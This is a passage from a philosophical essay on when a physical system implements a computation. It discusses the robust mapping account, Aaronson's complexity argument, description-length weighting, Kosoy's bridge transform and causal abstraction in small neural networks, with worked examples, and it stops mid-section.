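Perhaps one of P's two groupings is illegitimate for physical reasons. Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, present the main ideas of their 2024 book, which proposes a stricter rule for grouping physical states. They call their theory the robust mapping account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists its three conditions:

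- For every value of every variable in the computation, some part of the system must have physical states that map onto it.
- Transitions between the physical states must map onto transitions between the computational states, much as the simple mapping account requires.
- Each physical state in a group must tell us exactly as much about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps onto, neither more nor less.

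The last condition, physical-computational equivalence, is the most important addition. It excludes the rock in the morning sun, whose temperatures T and T+2 both map to 0. Somebody who knows that the temperature is T can tell that this is the first 0 in the sequence, but the state 0 alone doesn't show that. Chalmers's clock and dial should fail for the same reason, since a clock reading shows how far the run has gone. Kersten (2026), reviewing the book in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that the book uses the condition against an argument of this kind inspired by Chalmers.

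Anderson and Piccinini call a description "weak" if it satisfies only the first two conditions and "robust" if it satisfies all three. A "strong" description must also be usable, meaning that an agent can compute with the system on inputs of their choosing without other devices doing part of the computing. A robust description is enough for a system to count as computing. Replying to the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski in *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, Anderson and Piccinini accept that a machine too large for anybody to operate could still implement a computation.

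To apply the condition to P, suppose that all nine pairs of input bands are equally likely. Under the strict grouping, if the output is 0, there is a one-in-two chance that both inputs were 0. If we also know that the output was in the low band, this becomes certain, and if it was in the middle band, the chance falls to three in seven. The low and middle bands carry different amounts of information about the computation, although the strict grouping puts them together. The lenient grouping fails in the same way, because a high output means that both inputs were 1. So P is neither a robust AND gate nor a robust OR gate, though it may well be a robust three-valued gate.

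This result depends on counting information about earlier steps. If only later steps mattered, both groupings would pass, because each is a congruence. The stricter reading fits better with Anderson and Piccinini's statement that claims of indeterminate computation violate their condition.

In the same reply, however, Anderson and Piccinini allow a system to implement two computations at once if one is embedded in the other and both satisfy the condition. The four-band gate seems to qualify. If the AND-bits and OR-bits of its inputs vary independently, then the OR-bit of an output carries information about the OR-bits of the inputs and none about their AND-bits. The AND and OR computations therefore both satisfy the condition, and both are embedded in the gate's four-valued computation. In the three-band gate, the bits can't vary independently. So Anderson and Piccinini's condition distinguishes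 the two gates, as the algebraic criterion of complete overlap did.

The two criteria may disagree about the six-position wheel. Its two cycles overlap completely, but if we know where the wheel started, learning that it is at position 4 narrows down how many steps the two-cycle has taken more than learning only that its position is even. By the reasoning that excludes the rock, the wheel may not robustly implement the two-cycle.

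The condition could exclude too much. Suppose an ordinary AND gate's output were 0.1 volts when one input was low and 0.2 volts when both were. We could then work out how many inputs were low from the exact voltage, but not from the value 0. Engineers would still call it an AND gate. The condition also restricts only how we group states, not how we label the groups, so it doesn't determine whether the upper band of a two-band gate stands for "true" or "false".

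### What the gate is for

Before the robust mapping account, Piccinini developed a mechanistic account, which requires a computing system to have a teleological function. In a discussion below the post *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, Piccinini explains that such functions contribute to the goals of organisms, and that a process can contribute to those goals only if it is usable.

Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside P must determine which automaton counts, but he thinks it can be P's function within a larger mechanism rather than content. The relevant surroundings might extend only to the keyboard and display for an artificial computer, and to the sense receptors and muscle fibres for a brain. If P controls an arm that moves only when P's output is high, P's function is to compute AND, whether or not its voltages represent anything.

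Shagrir replies that an arm might move slightly at a middle voltage and vigorously at a high one, so we would again have to choose how to group the voltages. Asking what the movements achieve may not help either, because if the vigorous movement reaches apples, the slight one might reach small apples. Shagrir claims only that nobody has yet given a functional description that settles the matter, not that none could.

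Shagrir also describes a case in which function and content pick out different computations. P's low band represents apples, its middle and high bands both represent oranges, and the arm moves only when the output is high. Grouping the bands by content gives OR, while grouping them by their effect on the arm gives AND. Shagrir argues that we would cite OR to explain how the system sorts fruit, so content must help determine what it computes. But Shagrir also allows that AND might explain the arm's movement. This seems more like a reason to say that P computes both than a reason to choose OR, since each function explains something the other doesn't.

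The case is open to doubt, because it isn't obvious why a middle voltage should mean "orange" if the arm treats it just as it treats a low one. Shagrir supposes that the system has never produced a middle voltage, so the conflict has never shown up. On a theory that derives content from use, a middle voltage would presumably mean "apple", and content and function would agree.

The functional account can allow P to perform two computations at once, but only if two devices use its output. Suppose that, of the two detectors we imagined connecting to P earlier, the one that responds above 2.5 volts starts a fan and the other sets off a sprinkler. P's function would then be to compute OR for the fan and AND for the sprinkler. If somebody disconnected the fan for good, P would no longer have the function of computing OR, although nothing inside it would have changed. People who think that computation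 is intrinsic to a system will dislike this, but we ordinarily talk about functions this way, as when we say that a valve that no longer controls anything has lost its function even if it still opens and closes.

### What the gate is connected to

Hemmo and Shenker argue that physical connections alone can't single out a computation, though some philosophers hope they can. Suppose we connect P to a detector and say that P computes whatever function the detector responds to. The detector is itself a physical system with many properties. One may be correlated with one property of P through electromagnetic forces, and another with a different property of P through gravity. To find out what P computes, we would have to know which property of the detector counts. If we connect a second detector to the first, the same question arises about the second.

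Hemmo and Shenker end the regress with the identity theory, on which each type of mental state is a type of physical state. The regress would also end if we simply declared that certain inputs and outputs are the ones that matter, but they argue, following Putnam, that a theory of mind built on this would be a form of behaviourism. On the identity theory, one physical property of an observer's brain is identical with the observer's experience. Whatever that property is correlated with in a laptop determines which program the observer sees the laptop running. Hemmo and Shenker accept that this makes a person's mind a matter of physical properties and not of computation. The laptop still performs all its other computations, because the observer's brain only determines which one the observer notices.

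The regress is a serious problem for anyone who wants the physical facts to determine exactly one computation. It is less serious if we ask only whether a particular computation makes a difference to something else. Whether the fan starts when P's output is 3 volts is a physical fact, however many other properties the fan has. If the fan depends on OR and the sprinkler on AND, both computations have a role through these connections to P. But if we group the fan's states strangely enough, we could say the same of a great many other computations. So we also need some restriction on groupings, such as the one Anderson and Piccinini propose.

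P also makes it hard to say what a system computes without any reference to its surroundings. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) argues that what a system computes depends on its own causal organisation, meaning the differences its mechanisms make to later states when we intervene on them, and not on an observer's labels. The paper leaves open whether the environment or a purpose also plays a part. But P responds correctly to every intervention on its inputs under both groupings, so intervening on P can't show which grouping to use.

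### One gate and two arms

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, holds that computational theories describe real structures in the brain but that ordinary content is only a "gloss" on them. Shagrir explains in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that one function in this theory groups physical states into the symbols or signals that the system processes, and another assigns mathematical values to them. Neither function involves contents such as "apple". If content helped determine what a system computes, computation would be partly a gloss too, which Egan denies.

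Shagrir tests this with a gate that has only two bands, divided at 5 volts, and whose output is low only if both inputs are low. Its inputs come from pressure sensors on the left and right of a robot's gripping surface, and its output controls the arm. In one robot, contact produces a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm. In the other, contact produces a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm.

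| Contact | First robot: inputs and output | First robot's arm | Second robot: inputs and output | Second robot's arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |
| Left only | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | still |
| Right only | low, high → high | moves | high, low → high | still |
| Both | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |

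The first robot's arm moves if there is contact on either side, so we explain its movement by saying that the gate computes OR. The second robot's arm moves only if there is contact on both sides, so we say that the same gate computes AND. Shagrir argues that content accounts for the difference, because a high voltage represents contact in the first robot and a low voltage represents contact in the second.

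In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference is causal. How the gate responds to each pair of voltages is an internal fact about it, and the relevant external facts concern which voltages it receives, not what they represent. Egan thinks that once we have specified the gate's behaviour for every input, there is no indeterminacy left for content to resolve.

Egan is right that the table explains both arms without mentioning representation. But Egan slightly misdescribes the example by saying that the gate receives high voltages in one scenario and low voltages in the other. In both robots, the gate receives high and low voltages at different times. The robots differ in which voltage goes with contact. This is a causal difference, as Egan says, but it lies in how the sensors and the arm are connected to the gate. So if "OR" is the correct description of the gate in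 the first robot and "AND" in the second, that is because of the gate's surroundings, much as it is for Piccinini. Egan could avoid this by leaving truth values out of computational theories, as several mechanists do. Shagrir objects that mathematical content would then be a gloss too, and Egan wants it to be part of the theory.

The example involves only relabelling, since both robots use the same two groups of voltages, so it doesn't help to decide between the strict and lenient groupings of P. It does show how two descriptions can amount to one computation. Suppose we add a lamp to the first robot that lights up when the gate's output is low. The arm moves if there is contact on the left OR on the right, and the lamp lights if there is no contact on the left AND none on the right. The gate now seems to compute OR for the arm and AND for the lamp, at the same moment and with the same connections.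 But the lamp is on exactly when the arm is still, so we learn nothing from the lamp that we couldn't learn by watching the arm. The fan and the sprinkler are different, because the fan can run whether the sprinkler is on or off.

### What somebody wants to know

Perhaps no fact about P or its surroundings determines which computation it performs. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, concludes from the simple mapping account that implementation rests on "a purely observer-dependent act of ascription" and is not an intrinsic property of physical systems. On this view, P computes AND for one engineer and OR for the other, and there is no further question about which it really computes. A system can therefore implement two computations at once, but this does not make it special.

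Curtis-Trudel gives observers less freedom. On this account, a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups physical states and assigns a mathematical value to each group. Once we fix the scheme, we have to find out by experiment whether the system implements an AND gate. The choice of scheme isn't arbitrary either. Engineers design ordinary digital circuits to have one stable state near 0 volts and another at about 2 or 3 volts, so they have good reason to group voltages around those two values. They have less reason to call the higher one 1, and in some early electronic computers it stood for 0. For a brain, the scheme has to fit what we know about its anatomy and the person's behaviour, and several schemes may do so equally well.

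Two schemes can be appropriate for one machine at the same time. Curtis-Trudel mentions virtual machines, where we adopt a new scheme to see a computer as running a different operating system. The person who maintains the hardware and the person who uses the virtual machine both have good reasons for their schemes, and both descriptions are true.

Anderson and Piccinini want a general way to distinguish systems that compute from systems that don't. They compare the claim that everything computes everything to the claim that a block of marble already is every statue someone could carve from it. In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, Curtis-Trudel returns to Frege's pile of cards and replies that we count things without a general distinction of this kind, because the counts we don't want are answers to questions nobody asked.

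Anderson and Piccinini answer that a count depends on how we divide the pile into parts, not on the concept we apply. A thousand cat statues could be arranged in the shape of a cat, so the concept "cat statue" would give two counts, one and a thousand. Each way of dividing the pile gives exactly one number. They don't think every system has a unique computational description, but they argue that the groupings behind the triviality arguments capture nothing about how the system works.

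The two sides are closer than they sound, since both allow several true descriptions of one machine. But a description's usefulness isn't enough for counting computations. Usefulness might justify the even-and-odd reading of a counter, just as it might justify describing each of two programs separately. Only a fact about the machines themselves, such as independence, could explain why the programs are two processes and the counter is one.

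## Limits on the mapping from complexity theory and agent foundations

A grouping can satisfy Chalmers's strong conditionals even if the person who reads it has to do all the computation. For example, the device that only records its inputs counts as a parity tracker under a suitable grouping of its records. But someone has to count the 1s in the record to learn whether the device is in EVEN or ODD, and they could have counted them as the inputs arrived. They would have to test a number for primality to read the same record as the state of a prime-tester.

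This suggests a non-triviality condition that the mapping must not do the computing itself. To apply this condition, we need to measure how much a mapping does. We could measure the time and memory needed to use the mapping, or the length of its shortest description, but these give different results.

### Playing chess with a waterfall

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson uses a waterfall to develop the first measure. Suppose it has n possible starting states, s₁ to sₙ, and the laws of physics take each sᵢ to a different final state tᵢ. Let σ be any rearrangement of the numbers 1 to n. If we label sᵢ with i and tᵢ with σ(i), the waterfall takes every i to σ(i). Since σ could represent a chess program, there is a labelling under which the waterfall plays chess.

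Aaronson asks what would happen if somebody tried to play chess using a waterfall. They would have to convert a chess position into a starting state, let the water fall, and convert the final state into a move. Complexity theorists call such a procedure a reduction, and they call the device it consults an oracle. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess algorithm that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that takes similar time and memory. Consulting a chess computer, however, would save the player a lot of computation, because they would only have to type in a position and read off a move instead of searching through a vast number of continuations.

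The conjecture has no proof, but a small example shows why it is plausible. Suppose a wheel with eight positions advances one place each turn, and somebody says it tests numbers for primality. They set the wheel to a number, let it turn once, and read the label at the new position.

| Number and starting position | Position after one turn | Label at that position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | not prime |
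| 1 | 2 | not prime |
| 2 | 3 | prime |
| 3 | 4 | prime |
| 4 | 5 | not prime |
| 5 | 6 | prime |
| 6 | 7 | not prime |
| 7 | 0 | prime |

The wheel gives the right answer from every starting position, but its eight labels are just the list of answers shifted by one place, so anyone with the list can look up a number without the wheel. Covering a million numbers would take a million positions and a million labels. We could replace the labels with a short rule, "subtract one and test whether the result is prime", but then the rule does the whole test. A real prime-tester needs only two labels, one for a lit lamp and one for an unlit lamp, however many numbers it can test.

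Complexity theorists faced the same difficulty when they tried to identify the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If a reduction may also take polynomial time, it can ignore the oracle and solve the problem by itself, so it doesn't show which problems are hardest. They therefore usually allow the reduction only a very small working memory. Aaronson concludes that a claim that two computations are equivalent is empty unless translating between them takes less computing power than the computations themselves.

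The right limit on the reader depends on the computation. Tracking parity takes one bit of memory, so a reader with very little memory could use the recorder to track parity. A reader limited to ten digits of the record could not do this once the record is longer than ten digits. For very small automata, comparing the reader's work with the device's may not be informative, because telling whether a device is in state A or B can take as much work as alternating between the two states.

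Aaronson's test extends easily to simultaneous implementation, though he doesn't discuss it. In a large circuit of three-band gates, reading the result under either grouping only requires comparing the output voltages with a threshold, while working it out without the circuit requires evaluating every gate. The circuit therefore saves work under both groupings, and the test gives no reason to reject either.

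Another test is whether one run solves two problems, one for each grouping. With four-band gates it always does, because we can choose the inputs to the two computations independently. With three-band gates it does only if no input wire has to be 1 under the strict grouping and 0 under the lenient one, which excludes most pairs of problems when there are many wires. For the four-state counter, the even-or-odd reading saves almost no extra work, since anyone who knows the count can see whether it is even. The test separates these cases much as the algebraic criterion of complete overlap did.

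### Where the computing happened

In the forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, Manheim (2024) restates the argument with whole numbers in place of a waterfall. By Putnam's reasoning about the rock, the list 1, 2, 3 and so on implements any Turing machine, because we can pair step N of the machine with the number N. But somebody has to run the machine to write down the pairs, so Manheim concludes that the computation happened in running the machine and not in the list.

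One commenter objected that a mapping is inert because it does not move the popcorn (the post's other example of an object with no obvious computation). If a suitable mapping only has to exist, nobody has to run anything to produce it, but if somebody does have to produce it, it is unclear how a brain could compute anything before someone had mapped it. This is a good objection to Manheim's version, which depends on where and when the mapping was made. It has less force against Aaronson's, which compares the most efficient possible procedures, whether or not anyone has run them.

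Manheim also argues that mapping every Turing machine to the whole numbers would require solving the halting problem, which is the provably unsolvable problem of deciding for any program whether it ever stops. This seems to be a mistake, because we can find out what to pair with N just by running the machine for N steps. Manheim has in mind a finite mapping completed in advance, but Putnam's construction covers only a chosen period, so it needs only a fixed number of steps.

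Another commenter thought that excluding some mappings was progress, but that the thought experiments still show how hard it is to say objectively what a system computes. Manheim conceded that "refuting" was perhaps too strong, but pointed out that one can tell something isn't on fire without defining fire.

A third commenter proposed the ratio K(x | y) / K(x) as a measure, where x is a string that describes one second of activity in a person's nervous system and y is a string that describes one second of a sandstorm. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. The ratio is close to 0 if y contains nearly all the information needed to reconstruct x, and close to 1 if it contains almost none. The commenter worried that the choice of encoding still depends on what people find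 easy to read.

### Weighting mappings by length

Brian Tomasik, whose essay on interpreting physical systems as minds Manheim also discusses, suggests counting every mapping but giving most of them very little weight. For a physical system p, the proposal is

value of p = Σᵢ w(p, i) × V(c(p, i))

where i ranges over the possible mappings, c(p, i) is the computation that p performs under mapping i, V is the moral value of that computation, and the weights w for one system add up to 1. The weight could be proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that turns a full description of the system into the states of the computation. Tomasik also considers lowering the weight of mappings that are unreliable or would fail on other inputs.

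Under this proposal, a rock gets very little weight as a chess player because its mapping has to contain the chess program or a list of the program's states. A laptop's mapping only has to specify where the wires are and which voltages count as 1, and it can stay the same when the laptop runs a different program.

A theory called UDASSA uses a similar weighting to work out what an observer should expect to experience. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, sums it up as the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. *Summary of UDASSA* defines a string's weight under the universal distribution as the probability that a universal Turing machine prints it when given a random program. A particular program of length L has probability 2^(−L), so the weight of x is

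m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of q), summed over all programs q that print x.

Under the self-selection assumption, observers should treat their present experience as a random draw according to these weights. A program that prints an experience may first generate a universe and then locate the experience in it. The second part acts as a mapping, and if it needs 20 more bits, the experience becomes about a million times less likely. According to *UDASSA*, a page on the theory's history, Wei Dai first proposed the theory and later gave it up in favour of updateless decision theory.

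Description length and Aaronson's test measure different things. "Subtract one and test whether the result is prime" is a short rule that may take a long time to carry out, so a mapping can get a fairly high weight even though it does all the computing. Tomasik also notes that the shortest mappings lead to the simplest computations, such as one that is in its first state before noon and in its second state afterwards, and these would get far more weight than anything like a mind. We could give more weight to computations that predict the system's physical details, but then the laws of physics themselves might get the most weight.

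When one system runs two computations, each has its own description cost, but they may share part of it. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify the wires in a machine made of three-band gates, and 10 bits to specify a threshold. Each computation then costs 1,010 bits. Both together cost only 1,020, because we specify the wires once. In general, apart from a constant,

K(c₁, c₂ | p) ≤ K(c₁ | p) + K(c₂ | c₁, p).

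The last term is small if deriving the second computation from the first one and the system adds little complexity. Two unrelated patterns in a rock would share almost nothing, so we would have to count nearly the full complexity of each.

However, this saving is a poor guide to how many computations there are. Three-band and four-band machines save about the same amount, although only the four-band machine's computations are independent. The even-or-odd reading of the counter takes even fewer bits, only a few once we have the count, but hardly anyone would call it a second process.

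Tomasik's weights create another difficulty because they add up to 1 for each system. If a computer runs two programs with equally simple mappings, and no other mapping has much weight, each program gets about half. Starting the second program would then halve the moral value of a mind in the first. That doesn't make sense if both programs are running, though it might if the mappings were rival theories and only one could be true. The universal distribution avoids this problem because it divides weight among all possible strings instead of among the mappings of one machine.

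All these lengths also depend on the language in which we write the descriptions. A standard result, the invariance theorem, limits the difference. For any two universal programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The constant depends on the length of the program needed to translate between the languages, not on x. Changing the language can therefore change a weight of 2^(−K) by a factor of at most 2^c, which is about 10⁶⁰ if c is 200. This hardly matters when a rock's mapping is millions of bits longer than a laptop's. But the strict and lenient groupings of one gate differ by a few bits at most, and either could be shorter in a suitable language. So description length can give us a reason to ignore the rock, but not to choose between AND and OR. Researchers who match neural networks to algorithms face a related trade-off between simple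 maps and accurate ones.

### Whether the world would look different

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason and act, starts from a program's output instead of a mapping. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that a universe runs a program if the universe would look different if the program's output were different. For example, when a computer is running a program whose output nobody knows yet, the number that will appear on the screen depends on that output.

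Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives a formal definition and uses it to describe an agent that can work out from a theory of physics whether its own program is running. Let R be a finite set of programs, Σ a finite set of possible outputs, and Φ a finite set of possible physical states. Each element of Γ = Σ^R, called a computational universe, assigns an output to every program. Only one computational universe has all the outputs right, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which.

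A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. It consists of a set of weightings of the pairs in Γ × Φ, none of which the agent considers more likely than another. In each weighting, the weights are non-negative and add up to at most 1. The set must be non-empty, closed and convex, and if it contains a weighting, it must also contain every weighting that gives no pair a larger weight. A single probability distribution would not be enough because, as Kosoy explains in a comment on the post, more or less every program would then count as running.

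The bridge transform turns Θ into a belief about triples (y, α, x). Here y is the correct computational universe, x is the physical state, and α is a set of computational universes that the physical facts don't tell apart. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the program is realised. The transform, Br(Θ), contains every weighting θ of these triples that meets two conditions:

1. supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ
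2. for every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ

In the first condition, supp θ is the set of triples with positive weight, and elΓ is the set of pairs (y, α) in which y belongs to α. So the physical facts cannot rule out the correct computational universe.

The second condition requires that if the physical facts don't distinguish the members of α, we can swap one member for another without contradicting the hypothesis. The function s replaces y with another computational universe, id leaves α and x unchanged, and the star means that the weights move with the triples. Then χ deletes any triple whose new y is outside α, and pr drops α from the remaining triples. Θ must permit the result.

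The smallest example has one program, with output 0 or 1, and one lamp. The lamp is on exactly when the output is 1, so Θ permits only (0, off) and (1, on). If the program were unrealised, α would be {0, 1}. Replacing 0 with 1 in (0, {0, 1}, off) then gives (1, off), which Θ forbids. So α has to be {0} when the lamp is off and {1} when it is on, and the program is certainly realised.

Now suppose the lamp is broken and always off, so Θ permits (0, off) and (1, off). The same replacement passes, and the program may be unrealised. But α = {0} passes too. Replacing 0 with 1 gives a value outside α, so χ deletes it and leaves a weighting of zero, which every hypothesis permits. The broken lamp therefore doesn't show that the program isn't running.

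In between, the answer is a matter of degree. If the lamp is on 90 per cent of the time when the output is 1 and 20 per cent of the time when it is 0, the two distributions differ by 0.7, and the highest probability that the program is unrealised is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Ignorance of the wiring also matters. Suppose the lamp shows either the output or its opposite, with equal probability, and the physical state contains no record of which. The program is realised under either wiring, but it may not be realised under the mixture, because the lamp may then carry no information about the output.

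### Counting with the bridge transform

With two programs, A and B, there are four computational universes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If each program has its own lamp, both programs are realised. If there is instead a single lamp that is on when the outputs differ, then α can be {00, 11} when the lamp is off. The lamp then determines whether A and B agree without determining the output of either. Kosoy and Appel allow for such entanglement between computations, which is hard to count as either one computation or two.

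A circuit of three-band gates realises both results. For example, if its output wire is in the middle band, the strict result is 0 and the lenient result is 1, and nobody has to choose one grouping over the other.

However, realising a program in this sense is much easier than implementing one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* counts 7 × 9 as instantiated if 63 items anywhere are arranged in a 7-by-9 grid. If a hypothesis includes the fact that selection sort and mergesort always give the same result, a laptop that realises one also realises the other. To distinguish them, R would have to include programs that report intermediate steps, such as the order of the list after ten swaps.

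The problem of choosing a mapping also returns as a problem of choosing between hypotheses. A rock would realise a chess program under the hypothesis that the rock's state depends on the program's output. Kosoy's agent starts with a prior that favours simple hypotheses and uses observations to narrow them down. So the bridge transform still relies on description length, and on a choice of language, to make strange hypotheses unlikely.

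Kosoy's framework doesn't count how many copies of a program run on the same input. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy argues that there is no clear line between two servers in separate rooms, two servers side by side, and one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. UDASSA, by contrast, implies that a simulation on a computer two atoms thick counts for twice as much as one on a computer one atom thick. In Kosoy's framework, thickening the computer doesn't add a copy, but a universe can still run one program on two different inputs, or run two different programs.

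The best-known objection is that Kosoy's theory restricts what agents can want. As the broken lamp showed, they can never be certain that a program isn't running, because a more detailed description of the physics might reveal that it is. Since the agents plan for the worst case, it would be pointless for them to want a program not to run. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that an agent's loss never increase when more computational facts are realised. If a selfish agent can only ever experience a red room or a green room, experiencing both must be its best outcome and experiencing neither its worst, so death is the worst thing that can happen to it. More generally, adding a separate world can never make things worse, although people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory. Possible responses include accepting these consequences,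 concluding that humans aren't perfect physicalists, and concluding that the formalism is wrong.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the requirement by starting with only the members of Br(Θ) whose sets α are as large as possible. For the broken lamp, this leaves only α = {0, 1}, so the program is definitely unrealised. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and expected it to interfere with learning, because a computation ruled out under a coarse description of the lamp could then appear under a more detailed description of the same lamp.

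## Causal abstraction as a definition of implementation

Kosoy's agent has to infer from its observations how a lamp depends on a program. People who study artificial neural networks can test such dependence directly, because they can read every number inside a network as it runs, replace any of them, and see what changes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can measure or manipulate the small parts of a brain, an economy or the weather with this precision.

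Chalmers's strong conditionals describe what a system would do in states it may never enter. We can put a neural network into such a state and observe what it does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a definition of implementation on experiments of this kind. They describe the system and the computation as causal models, and require interventions on the system's detailed model to match interventions on the computation's simpler one. This relation is called causal abstraction, and it existed for some years before anyone used it to define implementation.

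### Running a model and changing it

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard's main example is a circuit, M, with four inputs and three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ.

B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)

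B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)

C = XNOR(B1, B2)

The circuit solves a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike. The pairs are alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0.

A hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. If we hold B2 at 0 during this run, B1 and B2 agree and C becomes 1. The same format covers other machines. A Turing machine's variables are the squares of its tape at each moment, and a combinatorial-state automaton's variables are its components.

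Suppose we have a detailed model L and a simpler model H. Let τ be a function from states of L to states of H, and ω a function from interventions on L to interventions on H. Then H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i, where Run gives the values of all the variables. We must get the same result whether we intervene on L and convert the outcome, or convert the intervention and run H. If one intervention includes another, their counterparts must be related in the same way.

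Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced this definition for models that include chance. They illustrate the need for it with research on cholesterol. Doctors once thought that total cholesterol affected the risk of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it increased the risk and others that it reduced it. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one harmful and one protective, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects. No exact transformation leads to a model in which the total causes the disease. Grouping a counter's states into "low" and "high" fails for much the same reason, because the group doesn't determine what happens next.

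*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that exact transformation is too permissive. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and only one set of outside conditions has nonzero probability, then any two models are exact transformations of each other. Putnam's rock raises the same problem, because a single undisturbed run can be matched to any computation.

In their next, less obvious example, X2 copies X1 in one model, while outside factors set X1 and X2 separately in the other. If the only allowed interventions are setting X1 in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second, each model again transforms into the other, even though X1 affects X2 only in the first. Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ determine which interventions correspond. Their "strong abstraction" also requires every intervention on the simpler model to have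 a counterpart in the detailed one.

A constructive abstraction must also assign each variable of H its own set of variables in L, and these sets may not overlap. This is close to Chalmers's rule that every component needs a separate region. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from some minor technical conditions, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't. So requiring separate parts seems to be a further assumption that doesn't follow from accounting for every intervention.

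### A small network that implements the circuit

A simple neural network has layers of units called neurons, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe one with thirteen variables that has M as a constructive abstraction. It has four inputs, X1 to X4, two layers of four neurons, H1 to H4 and K1 to K4, and an output Y. Each layer multiplies the previous one by a matrix of weights and then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others alone:

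H = ReLU(X W₁), K = ReLU(H W₂), Y = ReLU(K W₃)

```
W₁ =  1  -1   0   0      W₂ =  1  -1   1   0      W₃ =  1
     -1   1   0   0            1  -1   1   0            1
      0   0   1  -1           -1   1   0   1           -0.99
      0   0  -1   1           -1   1   0   1           -0.99
```

The last two weights have to be negative. With +0.99, the network would give the wrong answer whenever both pairs differ.

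H1 and H2 add up to the difference between X1 and X2, ignoring its sign. Call this p, and call the corresponding difference for the second pair q. The rest of the network computes

Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q),

which for inputs of 0 and 1 is positive only when exactly one pair differs.

To match the network to M, we pair M's inputs with the network's inputs, B1 with H1 and H2 together, B2 with H3 and H4 together, and C with Y. B1 is 1 when H1 = H2, B2 is 1 when H3 = H4, and C is 1 when Y is 0. We ignore the K neurons. The table shows the run from before, first undisturbed and then with B2 held at 0. To hold B2 at 0 in the network, we set H3 to 0 and H4 to 1, the values they would have if the second input pair were 0, 1.

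| | B1, B2, C in the circuit | H1 to H4 | K1 to K4 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 |
| Same input, B2 held at 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

The output matches in both rows, but the match holds only for values that the neurons take on some input. If both pairs match and we set H1 and H2 to 5, the rule "B1 is 1 when H1 = H2" still gives B1 = 1, so the circuit's output should be 1. But p is now 10 and Y is 0.1, which stands for an output of 0. Geiger and colleagues handle this by leaving the mapping undefined for values that no input produces. This seems reasonable, though the definition then doesn't cover everything we could do to the network.

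### New coordinates

Somebody designed this network so that each pair of H neurons would do one job. Networks that learn from examples usually spread each piece of information over many neurons, and each neuron carries parts of several pieces. Geiger and colleagues give a small example, in which two neurons store two bits, x1 and x2, in axes tilted by 20 degrees:

Y1 = 0.94 x1 + 0.34 x2

Y2 = −0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

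If both bits are 1, the activations are about 1.28 and 0.60. To change x1 to 0 without changing x2, we have to move them to 0.34 and 0.94. Neither neuron stores x1, but if we rotate the axes back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is x1 and the second is x2.

A translation re-describes a model with new variables so that every state of the old variables corresponds to exactly one state of the new ones. For a neural network, the translation is usually an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. Whether a system implements a given computation therefore depends on which translations we permit. We could permit none, only rotations, or every invertible function.

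Changing one of the new variables may require changing several old mechanisms together. Geiger and colleagues allow this if the changes behave like hard interventions, meaning that changes to different variables have the same result in either order and a later change to the same variable overrides an earlier one. Setting the tens digit of a number meets this condition, even though the digit is only part of the number, but flipping a bit doesn't, because flipping it twice has a different result from flipping it once.

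Translations allow cases that Chalmers's requirement of separate regions excludes, such as two signals at different frequencies in one wire. They also convert the position of the six-position wheel into its two remainders. Translations need some limit, as does the mathematical step that Chalmers proposed for virtual memory. Geiger, Harding and Icard use a second circuit to test how much a translation can do.

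### A circuit that takes another route

The second circuit, M*, has the same inputs and always gives the same answer as M:

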